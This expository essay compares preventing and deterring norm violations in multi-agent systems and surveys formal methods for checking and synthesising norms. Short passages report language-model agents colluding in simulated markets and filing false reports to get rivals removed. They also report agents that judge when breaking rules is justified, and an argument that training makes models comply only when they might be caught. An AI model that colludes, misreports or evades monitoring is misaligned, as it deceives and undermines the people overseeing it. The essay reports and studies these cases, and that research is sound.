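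Suppose, for example, that the check takes four minutes of the courier's time and four of the addressee's, and that each minute is worth €0.20. The check then costs €1.60 per parcel. If 1% of parcels are damaged and the average loss is €30, the check prevents an average loss of only €0.30 per parcel. At that damage rate, the check is worthwhile only for parcels whose damage would cost more than €160. For the rest, the postal service does better to deliver quickly and compensate the addressees of damaged parcels.

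Prevention also relies on the designer's foresight. Grossi and colleagues point out that policy makers, too, have limited reasoning powers and make norms under uncertainty. Enforcement lets an agent respond to situations the designer did not anticipate. Grossi and colleagues say most people therefore prefer enforcement, at least when the legal system is reliable, but cite no evidence for this.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. Suppose that without enforcement, cars would break the limit 1,000 times a day, including 10 times in emergencies. A device that limits every car's speed would stop all of these violations. A fine that the authorities waive in emergencies might stop 90% of the other 990, leaving 99 violations without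 a good reason. The device is then better only if preventing those 99 violations is worth more than letting the 10 emergency cars speed.

A designer could program the device to make an exception for emergencies, but would have to define them in advance. Some enforcement systems have the same limit. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language in which a rule can fine an agent unless the program has recorded an emergency. In the system Slavkovik and colleagues propose, the agent gives its reasons after the violation. The institution checks them against the evidence and may waive the sanction, but the norm and the record of the violation remain. This can cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, but someone has to judge each case, and agents have a reason to invent emergencies.

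Agents that may break rules also need to judge when this is justified. *PAVE* (2026) describes simulated agents that use a language model to make such judgments, for instance whether to stop at a red light. The model rates the benefit of a violation separately from its legitimacy. A violation is legitimate only if it meets three criteria, however large its benefit. One criterion is that it must be the minimum action needed.

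### Violations that serve a society

A stronger argument for deterrence is that some violations can benefit society as a whole, a claim that Grossi and colleagues attribute to Castelfranchi's *Formalising the informal?* (2003). For example, *Fighting corruption with transparent organizations* warns that anti-corruption programmes can suppress rule-breaking that helps an organisation function, and so lead to a work-to-rule regime, in which people follow every rule to the letter and work suffers.

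Grossi and colleagues use chess to illustrate how violations can be useful. A player who can distract the opponent with an illegal move has more strategies, but this does not show a benefit to society, because the opponent loses what the player gains. Their other example is more convincing. If players can cheat, an institution can give a better reputation to those who rarely do, and admit only players with a high reputation to tournaments. It could not tell players apart this way if cheating were impossible, because they would all have the same record of compliance.

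Slavkovik and colleagues divide intentional violations into four types and propose a different response to each:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| direct disobedience | a taxi speeds to save time and hopes nobody notices | impose the sanction and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| justified exception | a taxi speeds to get a patient to hospital | record the violation and waive the sanction |
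| civil disobedience | activists openly post banned images to protest against the ban | impose the sanction and record the protest as a reason to review the norm |
| trolling | a rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines do not matter to the owner | impose the sanction and ignore the case when reviewing the norm |

They argue that each type supports a function of the system, such as auditing or reform. But only justified exceptions and civil disobedience are reasons to keep violations possible, because the responses to direct disobedience and trolling deal with problems that prevention would remove.

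Preventing violations can hide the harm a norm causes. In the activists' example, a social media platform bans images of female nipples, including those in videos about breast self-examination. Activists post them anyway, accept being banned and draw attention to the rule. If a filter blocked the images before anyone saw them, the platform would have less evidence that its rule was causing harm. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that because people are easier to constrain in digital environments than in physical ones, designers are tempted to replace norms with constraints, which can violate people's basic rights.

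Violations are one way for a designer to learn that a rule and actual practice differ. One objection is that a useful violation only shows that the norm is badly written, so the designer should correct the norm instead of tolerating violations. *Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) supports part of this, recommending that organisations bring their rules closer to established practice and strengthen agreement on them, but the designer has to know about the difference before correcting it. This suggests that when violations do little harm, the designer should start by enforcing a new norm, and regiment it only after enforcement has revealed few good reasons for breaking it.

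### How much the agents decide for themselves

Deterrence also depends on how the agents make decisions. In the 2006 paper, Grossi and colleagues use a hierarchy of four types of agent from Harko Verhagen's doctoral thesis:

| Type of agent | What it decides for itself | How it treats a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| reactive | nothing beyond its built-in responses to its surroundings | as one more event in its surroundings |
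| plan-autonomous | how to reach its goals | as an obstacle to its plan |
| goal-autonomous | also which goals to pursue | as an obstacle it may avoid by changing its plan or goal |
| norm-autonomous | also which goals are legitimate under the norms | as a cost or, if it wants to comply, as something bad in itself |

An institution can easily stop a reactive or plan-autonomous agent from reaching its goal by disabling an action it needs. Grossi and colleagues remark that this is more an incentive for the developer to redesign the agent than a punishment for the agent. Goal-autonomous agents are harder to control because they can find another route to their goal or choose a different goal. Norm-autonomous agents can do this too, and they understand when a sanction will follow. If such an agent breaks a norm, it has probably considered the sanction and decided that the violation was still worthwhile.

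Sanctions can work at least as well on more autonomous agents as on simpler ones. Perfect enforcement assumes an agent that calculates the cost of a fine, and a large enough fine makes such an agent comply. A reactive agent may keep incurring the same fine until its developer intervenes. Greater autonomy makes sanctions less effective mainly when the agent can avoid them.

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) groups agents more simply, into three types. Outside agencies may regiment agents that are unaware of norms. Norm-aware agents decide whether to comply by considering their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help create and revise norms. A designer has an additional reason to let value-aware agents violate a norm, since their objections may improve it.

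The designer of an open system usually does not know which types of agent will join. Grossi and colleagues conclude that no sanction is guaranteed to deter all of them, because different developers build agents that work in different ways. A fine restricts only an agent with a limited budget. A ban does not matter to an agent that has already achieved its goal, nor does a loss of reputation where nobody consults reputations. Probation is pointless for an agent that does not treat it as a warning. Human institutions can rely on most people disliking fines and prison, but a designer cannot assume this of unknown software. If most norm-autonomous agents were built to want to comply, milder sanctions would be enough.

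The conclusion concerns guarantees, so sanctions may still work in most cases. *Institutional AI* tested this in simulated markets where two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce and could collude by dividing the market between them. There were six combinations of models, some from different providers, and 90 runs under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without any rules against it. A written ban brought no reliable improvement, but a public system of sanctions reduced severe collusion to 5.6%. That may be enough where a violation costs money, but not where a single violation would be a disaster.

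### Who enforces the norm

Deterrence also requires reliable enforcers. The 2006 paper argues that one level of enforcement is enough when the designer programs the enforcers. If so, the designer's only realistic options are to regiment all the norms or to leave some open to violation and regiment their enforcement.

The argument holds for reacting to violations but is weaker for checking for them. A program can impose a fine every time it registers a violation, but a false report can make it register the wrong ones even if it follows its instructions. The exception that Grossi and colleagues make for outside enforcers already matters in practice in some systems. Yan and colleagues consider a central enforcer impractical in large, highly distributed systems and want agents to supervise one another.

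In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when an automatic enforcer relies on reports from the agents it governs. Language models competed in three simulated settings: advertising on social media, answering users' requests as rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were bad actors. Some of these were models the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. The enforcer removed any agent that another agent reported.

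In the advertising and chatbot settings, the trained bad actors filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones even though the enforcer carried out its instructions perfectly. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad actor filed mostly accurate reports, perhaps because overfishing by others reduced its own catch. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports there too.

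Ye and Steinhardt got better results by estimating each agent's reliability over time and imposing growing penalties for repeated false reports. Their best method removed good agents half as often as the simple one at the same rate of removing bad agents. In the 2006 paper's terms, penalties for false reports are a second level of enforcement, so one level is enough only if the designer controls the checks as well as the reactions. A designer who must rely on outside reports should include the resources needed to verify them when comparing deterrence with prevention.

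### Changing the agents instead

Bench-Capon compares prevention and deterrence with a further option, changing what the agents want. The example, adapted from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, concerns two machine gunners who have to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive. The mission succeeds if at least one of them stays. Each wants above all to avoid death, and would also like to avoid capture:

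| A gunner's choice | If the other stays | If the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| stay | may survive or die | dies |
| run | escapes unharmed | is captured |
| run, if the army shoots deserters | is shot | is shot |

Without intervention, running is better for each gunner whatever the other does. Both therefore run, the enemy captures them and the mission fails. The army has three remedies:

- **Removing actions:** The army chains the gunners to their guns, so they cannot run.
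- **Changing outcomes:** The army shoots deserters. Staying then dominates running, because it offers a chance of survival if the other gunner stays and is no worse if the other runs.
- **Changing preferences:** The army builds so much loyalty or regimental pride that the gunners would rather risk death than desert. They can still run and would still escape, but they no longer want to.

Changing an agent's preferences alters the agent and leaves its environment as it was. The designer in the models of Grossi and colleagues cannot do this, because the agents' inner workings are out of reach. The models' game trees also cannot distinguish such a change from perfect enforcement. Perfect enforcement changes only the robot arm's payoffs, and the same tree could describe an arm that had come to dislike moving stacks. The difference matters in practice when the arm is moved to a workshop where nobody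 imposes the fine. An arm that dislikes moving stacks keeps that preference there, but one that complied only to avoid the fine no longer has a reason to comply.

*Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (Castelfranchi, 2013) objects to treating norms only as a way to block choices or change how people evaluate their options, because norms can also give people new goals. Human institutions can instil such goals by teaching and persuading their members. For AI systems, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that training cannot instil norms and instead favours models that comply only under certain conditions. If so, even a developer who can retrain an agent still needs to prevent or deter violations.

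Sometimes agents' existing preferences will lead them to comply once they know the norm, as with drivers who only need to agree on a side of the road. Bench-Capon similarly notes that if both trains in the tunnel example care most about safety, a rule that gives one direction priority lets the other train wait briefly and pass safely. Before paying for barriers or inspectors, a designer should check whether announcing the norm is enough.

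### Example: paying before boarding a train

Suppose a railway requires passengers to pay a €2 fare before boarding. It carries 10,000 passengers a day and values their time at €0.20 a minute. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The railway considers three methods:

- **Barrier:** Gates open only for passengers who have paid. They cost €1,800 a day and delay each passenger by six seconds, which adds €200. About 1% of passengers still get through without paying.
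- **Fine with inspectors:** Five inspectors cost €180 a day each and check 5% of passengers during the journey. The fine has to exceed €2/0.05 = €40 to make non-payment unprofitable on average, so the railway sets it at €60. About 6% still do not pay, because they forget, misjudge the risk or do not expect to have to pay the fine.
- **Refundable deposit:** Each passenger carries a card with a €20 deposit. Readers in the train doors detect the card and deduct the fare and a €5 penalty if its holder has not paid. The readers and cards cost €740 a day. Passengers could leave their cards at home, so two inspectors, who cost €360, check 2% of passengers and fine anyone without a card €120. Each day 500 visitors spend three minutes getting a card, which adds €300. About 3% of passengers do not pay before boarding.

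Let *h* be the harm that the railway attributes to each violation. It may be less than the fare if many of these passengers would otherwise not have travelled, and more if other passengers stop paying when they see them. The total cost per day is

running cost + cost of passengers' time + *h* × number of violations

| | Barrier | Inspectors | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | €1,800 | €900 | €1,100 |
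| Passengers' time | €200 | €0 | €300 |
| Violations | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| **Total if *h* = €1** | €2,100 | **€1,500** | €1,700 |
| **Total if *h* = €2** | €2,200 | €2,100 | **€2,000** |
| **Total if *h* = €5** | **€2,500** | €3,900 | €2,900 |

Inspectors are the cheapest method if *h* is below about €1.67, the deposit is cheapest if *h* is between that value and €3, and the barrier is cheapest if *h* is above €3.

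The totals leave out income from penalties. With the inspectors, the railway would impose about 30 fines a day and collect €1,800, or €3 for each unpaid trip. Since the fare is €2, a railway that counted this income would profit from violations and have no reason to reduce them.

The barrier also stops people who have a good reason to board without paying, such as a broken ticket machine. With the other methods, they can board and ask the railway to waive the penalty. At *h* = €5, the barrier has a €400 advantage over the deposit. If it turns away 10 such passengers a day, it loses that advantage once each refusal does more than €40 of harm.

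The result also depends on the violation rates. At *h* = €2, inspectors would be cheaper than the deposit if fewer than 5.5% of passengers failed to pay, instead of 6%. A campaign that cost €100 a day and brought the rate down to 4% by persuading passengers to pay would reduce the total for inspectors to €1,800, making inspectors the cheapest method. The railway should therefore try inspectors on one line before buying gates for every line.

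## Checking a transformation and searching for one automatically

The robot arm's tree is small enough to check by hand. In a system with thousands of states, a designer needs an algorithm to test whether a transformed model meets the compliance criterion, and may also want one that searches for a suitable transformation.

### Model checking

Model checking means testing by algorithm whether a formula is true in a model. The designer builds the transformed model, writes the compliance criterion as a formula and runs the test. A common language for such formulas is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed to describe what groups of agents can achieve. For example, the formula

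⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩G ¬*viol*(*i*)

means that agent *i* has a strategy that keeps it from ever committing a violation, whatever the other agents do. The brackets name the agents who choose the strategy, and G means "always". X in its place would mean "in the next state", and F would mean "eventually".

If the brackets contain the empty group ∅, nobody chooses a strategy, so the rest of the formula has to hold however the agents act. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*viol*(*i*) therefore expresses the criterion *P* ⊆ *C* for the norms on agent *i*. The two formulas give different results for three versions of the robot arm's tree:

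| Tree | ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩G ¬*viol*(*i*) | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*viol*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| starting tree, where "−" is a violation | true | false |
| "−" removed | true | true |
| "+" and "−" both violations | false | false |

The bottom row describes a norm that the arm cannot obey. Testing ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩G ¬*viol*(*i*) before attaching a fine reveals such norms.

To evaluate ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩G φ for a group *A*, the algorithm starts with the set of all states where φ is true. It then removes every state from which *A* cannot force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The formula is true in the states that remain. In the arm's starting tree, the set begins as {w1, w2}. If the arm chooses its own moves, w1 stays in the set because the arm can go to w2. If the group is empty, w1 drops out because one of its arrows leads to w3. (Plays in ATL never end, so w2 and w3 each need an arrow back to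 themselves.)

Model checking for ATL is P-complete, so it takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula, and is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. But the model can be very large. It needs an entry for every joint action in every state, and ten agents with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions. A system described by 20 independent facts can have over a million states.

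ATL has no operator for "in every equilibrium", so these formulas cannot express *E* ⊆ *C*. In a finite tree, a designer can test that criterion by working backwards from the end. In endless games with temporal goals, the main problems of checking what happens in equilibrium are 2EXPTIME-complete. Verifying that violations are impossible is therefore much easier in such systems than verifying that they are irrational.

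### Writing the transformation into the formula

With LAMB, short for Logic for ATL Model Building, a designer can describe a change to a model and its effect in a single formula. Galimullin and colleagues give every state a name and build all changes from three updates:

- *p*α := ψ makes the fact *p* true at the state named α if ψ is true at the current state, and false otherwise.
- α →*A* β redirects the arrow for the joint action *A* at state α, so that it leads to state β.
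- new(α), which they write as a circled α, adds a state named α. Every fact is false there, and every action leads back to the same state.

The formula [π]φ means that φ is true after the update π. For the robot arm,

[w1 →"−" w1]⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*viol*(*i*)

means that no violation can occur once "−" leads back to w1, and it is true at w1. The construction that marks failures to coordinate with a fine takes 13 updates.

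LAMB also shows that a designer needs to know more than what the agents can achieve. Suppose two systems each have two states and two agents, who each choose *a* or *b*. In the first system, the agents move to the other state by choosing the same action. In the second, they move by choosing different actions. Together the agents can stay or move in either system, but neither agent can force anything alone. No ATL formula distinguishes the two systems. Redirecting the arrow for *aa* at the starting state back to that state lets agent 1 keep the first system there by choosing *a*. The same update changes nothing in the second system, where *aa* already led back.

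Model checking for LAMB is still P-complete. The algorithm builds the updated model for each update in the formula and then proceeds as for ATL. Each update adds at most one state, so the models stay small enough to check in polynomial time. If formulas may also contain choices between updates, as in "φ will be true whichever of these two repairs we carry out", checking becomes PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder. A short formula with many such choices can describe a very large number of combinations of updates.

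### Searching for a transformation

The search problem is to decide, given a model, a formula φ and a number *n*, whether some sequence of updates of size at most *n* makes φ true. Galimullin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete.

One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Given a suitable sequence π, the model-checking algorithm can confirm in polynomial time that [π]φ is true.

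The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "*p* or not *q* or *r*", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The reduction uses a model with one agent and one state, where all the variables are false and every action leads back to the same state. The formula φ is the conjunction of the conditions, and *n* is large enough to set every variable to true. A suitable update exists exactly when a satisfying assignment exists, because the update only has to set the right variables to true. A fast method for finding updates would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

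This proof uses only relabelling. For the robot arm, a search that is allowed to relabel states could remove the violation label from w3, so the designer has to exclude such updates or state the goal in terms of the blocks.

NP-completeness is less of an obstacle when the designer wants only a small change. For example, a model with ten states and two agents, each with two actions, has 40 arrows. There are 360 ways to redirect one of them, 63,180 ways to redirect two and about 7.2 million ways to redirect three. A computer can check all of these, but the number of possibilities soon becomes too large if the designer allows more arrows to be redirected.

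### Granting and revoking actions

In ATL-D, a logic that Galimullin and colleagues published in 2026, an update changes which actions agents have. Each update specifies an action, the agents who gain or lose it, and a condition that a state must meet for the change to apply there. The formula has(*i*, *a*) means that agent *i* currently has action *a*.

Their example uses the two robots that must bring an oxygen tank to a patient called Bob without first taking it onto the warm balcony. The salon, the balcony and Bob's room form a circle, with the balcony one step to the left of the salon and Bob's room one step to the right. The tank moves only if both robots push in the same direction. Robot 1 can push left or right, but robot 2 can only push left, so at first they can reach Bob only through the balcony.

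The designer can grant robot 2 the action "right", revoke robot 1's action "left" outside Bob's room, or do both. Two formulas test the result in the salon. The first, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(at Bob R ¬warm), where R stands for "releases", means that the tank must stay out of the warm area until it has reached Bob. The second, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F at Bob, means that the robots can deliver the tank if they cooperate.

| Change | Is the tank safe? | Can the robots deliver it? |
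|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| grant "right" to robot 2 | no | yes |
| revoke "left" from robot 1 | yes | no |
| both | yes | yes |

If the designer revokes only "left", robot 1 can only push right and robot 2 can only push left, so the tank stays in the salon. It never gets warm there, but Bob doesn't get his oxygen. A designer who tested only the safety formula would accept this result. Even after both changes, the robots can leave the tank in the salon, because robot 2 can keep pushing left.

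Model checking for ATL-D is P-complete, and deciding whether a suitable update of bounded size exists is NP-complete. This second problem remains NP-complete even if the designer cannot change labels and may only grant actions or only revoke them.

An extension of ATL-D covers agents who are unsure where they are. Suppose robot 1 has only a Wi-Fi sensor, which cannot distinguish the salon from the balcony, and robot 2 has only a temperature sensor, which cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room. Granting "right" to robot 2 everywhere no longer ensures that they can deliver the tank in one step, because robot 1 should push right from the salon but left from the balcony and doesn't know which it is in. If the designer grants robot 2 the action only in the salon and informs robot 1 of this condition, both robots learn that they are in the salon and can deliver the tank. Changing the available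 actions can therefore change what the agents know. Model checking for this extension is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means it takes polynomial time only for an algorithm that can get immediate answers to NP problems.

### Norms that interfere with each other

ATL-D also shows why implementing norms one at a time is risky. Suppose an agent has only the actions *a* and *b*. One norm forbids *a* and another forbids *b*. Since ATL-D cancels any removal that would leave an agent with no action, the result depends on the order:

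| What the designer does | Actions left at the end |
|---|---|
| revokes *a* and *b* at once | *a* and *b* |
| revokes *a*, then *b* | *b* |
| revokes *b*, then *a* | *a* |

When the designer revokes *a* first, the agent has only *b* left, so the attempt to revoke *b* fails. The earlier norm takes priority even if the later one matters more. To detect the failure, the designer has to test ¬has(*i*, *a*) ∧ ¬has(*i*, *b*) after the last update, instead of testing each norm only when implementing it.

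The order of updates can matter even when every agent has spare actions, because an earlier update may change where a later one applies. Suppose both robots can push in either direction, and the designer revokes "left" from each robot wherever the two could bring the tank to the balcony in the next step. If the designer updates both robots at once, they both lose "left" in the salon and can only push the tank to Bob. If the designer updates robot 1 first, the robots can no longer bring the tank from the salon to the balcony, so robot 2 keeps "left" there and can hold the tank in place.

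### Searching for social laws

Researchers had already studied a similar search problem for social laws. The inputs are a model of the system and a goal, and the output is a list of forbidden actions for each agent and state. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete in their framework. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge later expressed goals in ATL and distinguished three tasks: checking whether a given law achieves the goal, deciding whether any law does, and constructing one. All three become model-checking problems in their approach, so existing ATL model checkers can solve them.

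The search is difficult because deleting arrows can help one goal and harm another. Deleting arrows never harms a goal about every path, such as "no two cars ever collide", as long as each state keeps at least one arrow. But it never helps a goal that requires some path to exist, such as "the ambulance can still reach the hospital". A law that has to meet both goals must remove enough arrows to prevent collisions while leaving the ambulance a path to the hospital.

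If several laws achieve the goal, the designer must also choose among them. *Conservative Social Laws* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge) recommends the smallest change from the status quo that achieves the goal, on the grounds that people are more likely to accept it. This is a reason to minimise the number of changes even when computing time is not a concern.

Some changes may also use more of the designer's budget than others. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) specifies how much of the budget it takes to remove or add each arrow, and lets the designer make changes while the system is running. In one example, a security engineer wants to keep a user out of a server's administration module. With a budget of 2 before each of the user's moves, the engineer can permanently remove the two arrows that lead to the module from other states. Which arrow to remove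 first depends on where the user is. Deciding whether the engineer has a successful strategy within a given budget is PSPACE-complete.

The same example shows the limits of adding arrows. A user who types a wrong password gets stuck in an error state. For a price of 1, the engineer can add an arrow back to the login page, but this cannot make the user follow it.

### Norms with memory

A social law of this kind depends only on the system's current state. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues study norms that also depend on what happened earlier. They represent a dynamic norm as a small machine with an internal state. At each step, the machine reads the state of the system, outputs the actions each agent may not take, and updates its internal state.

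In their example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. If both wait, the system's next state is "rest", and if agent 2 asks, it is "work". The objective is that two moments of rest follow every moment of work. A machine with two internal states, "open" and "closed", achieves this. When it is open, it allows asking unless the system is at work, in which case it forbids asking and then closes. When it is closed, it forbids asking and then opens.

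| Moment | System | Machine | May agent 2 ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | open | no |
| 2 | rest | closed | no |
| 3 | rest | open | yes |
| 4 | work, if agent 2 asked | open | no |

The system is at rest at moments 2 and 3, so a norm without memory must treat both moments the same way. Allowing asking at both would break the objective at moment 2, while forbidding it at both would prevent agent 2 from ever asking again.

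The search takes as input the actions that agents can take, the norms already in force and an objective in ATL\*, a more expressive version of ATL. Alechina and colleagues focus on regimented norms, for which the designer doesn't need to know what the agents want, but say their method can easily be adapted to norms with sanctions.

One way to find a norm is to treat it as the strategy of an extra player in the game and search for a winning strategy. In the worst case this is very slow. The problem is in (*k* + 1)-EXPTIME, where *k* is the number of times the objective switches between "some strategy" and "every strategy". In typical cases *k* is 1 or 2, so the bound on the running time is a tower of two or three exponentials. For an input of size 5, two exponentials give 2^(2⁵), or about 4.3 billion. Choosing which existing norms to remove to meet a new objective is 2EXPTIME-complete.

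The method can also prevent new norms from undermining old goals. Suppose a town wants to stop a group of young offenders from holding a road race. A norm that makes driving fast illegal for everyone would prevent the race, but it would also limit ambulances to 20 miles per hour. Alechina and colleagues recommend joining the old objectives to the new one with "and" before searching. The search then has to find a narrower norm, such as one that forbids only the offenders to drive fast.

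Designers who have no model can instead search for a norm using records of past behaviour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding a norm from recorded sequences of behaviour, each labelled by whether it met the system's objective, is NP-complete. Because the records are only a sample, a norm that fits them perfectly may still fail on unrecorded behaviour.

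### Do the agents gain by complying?

Deleting a social law's forbidden arrows from a model shows what happens if everyone obeys. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) test whether the agents have a reason to obey. Each agent decides whether to comply before the system starts. Agents that comply never use their forbidden arrows, while the others may use any of their arrows. Each agent ranks its goals, and its payoff is how many ranks higher its best guaranteed goal is with the norm than without it.

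In their example, two agents share a resource. Whoever has it can keep it or hand it over, and a norm forbids keeping it. Without the norm, the best that either agent can be sure of is that getting the resource always remains possible, which is goal 4 on its list. If both comply, each is sure to get the resource again and again, which is goal 6. If only the other agent complies, an agent also has the option of keeping the resource for good, which is goal 7. The payoffs, with agent 1's first, are:

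| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer general compliance to having no norm. But if one complies, the other gets 3 by breaking the norm and only 2 by following it. At least one agent breaks the norm in each of the game's three pure-strategy equilibria. The norm therefore fails even the weakest compliance criterion, although it would pass a model check that assumes obedience.

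Let *K* be the original model, *K*†η the model in which everyone follows the norm η, and *K*†η₋ᵢ the model in which everyone except *i* follows it. If *u*ᵢ is the rank of the highest goal that *i* is sure of, general compliance is a Nash equilibrium when

*u*ᵢ(*K*†η) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*K*†η₋ᵢ) for every agent *i*.

Checking this for a given norm takes polynomial time, because it needs only a limited number of model checks. Deciding whether any such norm exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. The payoffs are based on ranks, so subtracting a fine of 2 from them would be meaningless. To use fines with this test, a designer must find out where avoiding a fine ranks on each agent's list.

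### Does the goal survive if some agents do not comply?

Some agents may not comply with a norm even if complying is in everyone's interest, for example because a message about the norm fails to arrive or a virus takes over a program. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) therefore ask, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, how much non-compliance a norm can tolerate before the system misses its goal.

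They describe a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents take turns, and each needs certain equipment at the same time:

- Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC.
- Agent *b* needs the printer and a scanner.
- Agent *c* needs a scanner and a PC.
- Agent *d* needs a scanner.

The norm is that an agent who has everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The goal is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again.

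Agents *a* and *b* must both comply, because either could keep the only printer for good. But their compliance is not enough, because *c* and *d* could keep both scanners, and *b* would never get one. The goal is safe if *a*, *b* and at least one of *c* and *d* comply. A designer who can supervise only three agents should therefore choose *a*, *b* and either *c* or *d*.

Ågotnes and colleagues define a norm's resilience as the largest number *k* such that the goal is still met when any *k* agents ignore the norm. It depends on what the agents need:

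| Agents | Who has to comply | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| all four, with the needs above | *a*, *b*, and *c* or *d* | 0 |
| only *b*, *c* and *d* | any two | 1 |
| all four, but each needs only a PC | any two | 2 |

In the bottom row, two agents who ignore the norm can keep two of the PCs, but the other two can share the third.

Checking whether a group's compliance is enough is co-NP-complete in general, because the goal must hold no matter who else complies. If the goal concerns every path, as it does here, one model check is enough, for the case where nobody outside the group complies. Additional compliance only removes arrows, which cannot make such a goal fail. Finding a norm that works whenever a given reliable group complies is harder. It is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

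### What a proof about a model leaves unproved

A model check proves that a property holds in the model. The property holds in the real system only if the model is accurate in the respects that matter. In the oxygen-tank example, the proof that the tank stays safe assumes that it doesn't move when the robots push in opposite directions. If robot 2 is stronger, it can push the tank onto the balcony while robot 1 pushes the other way. The tank then gets warm, even though the formula is still true of the model. Designers also have to simplify large systems to make checking feasible, and each simplification is another assumption of this kind.

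An accurate model can become outdated. Catta and colleagues mention a new metro route that causes bottlenecks at interchange stations. If the model has a fixed set of connections, a proof from before the route opened doesn't cover the new network, and the designer has to run the check again.

For norms with sanctions, the result also depends on detecting violations. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, note that observing every action is often too expensive or impossible. Traffic authorities, for instance, install speed radars only in a few critical places.

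In one example, three robots serve six offices, and a norm forbids moving into an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the start, robot 1 is in office *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. Robot 1 then moves from *a* to *b*, while the other two move into *a*. Robots 2 and 3 have broken the norm, because robot 1 was in *a* when they set off, but the cameras record only robot 1's permitted move.

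A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving office *a*. Robot 3 was in *e* two steps earlier, so it must have entered *a* while the norm forbade this. No camera records robot 2 in either step, so the monitor cannot infer its violation in the same way. Criado and Such developed algorithms that reconstruct unobserved actions in this way, and found that they considerably increase the number of violations detected.

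A designer can model the cameras by attaching the fine to a separate label for detected violations. Model checking can then reveal routes where a robot can break the norm without being fined, provided the model correctly represents what each camera sees.
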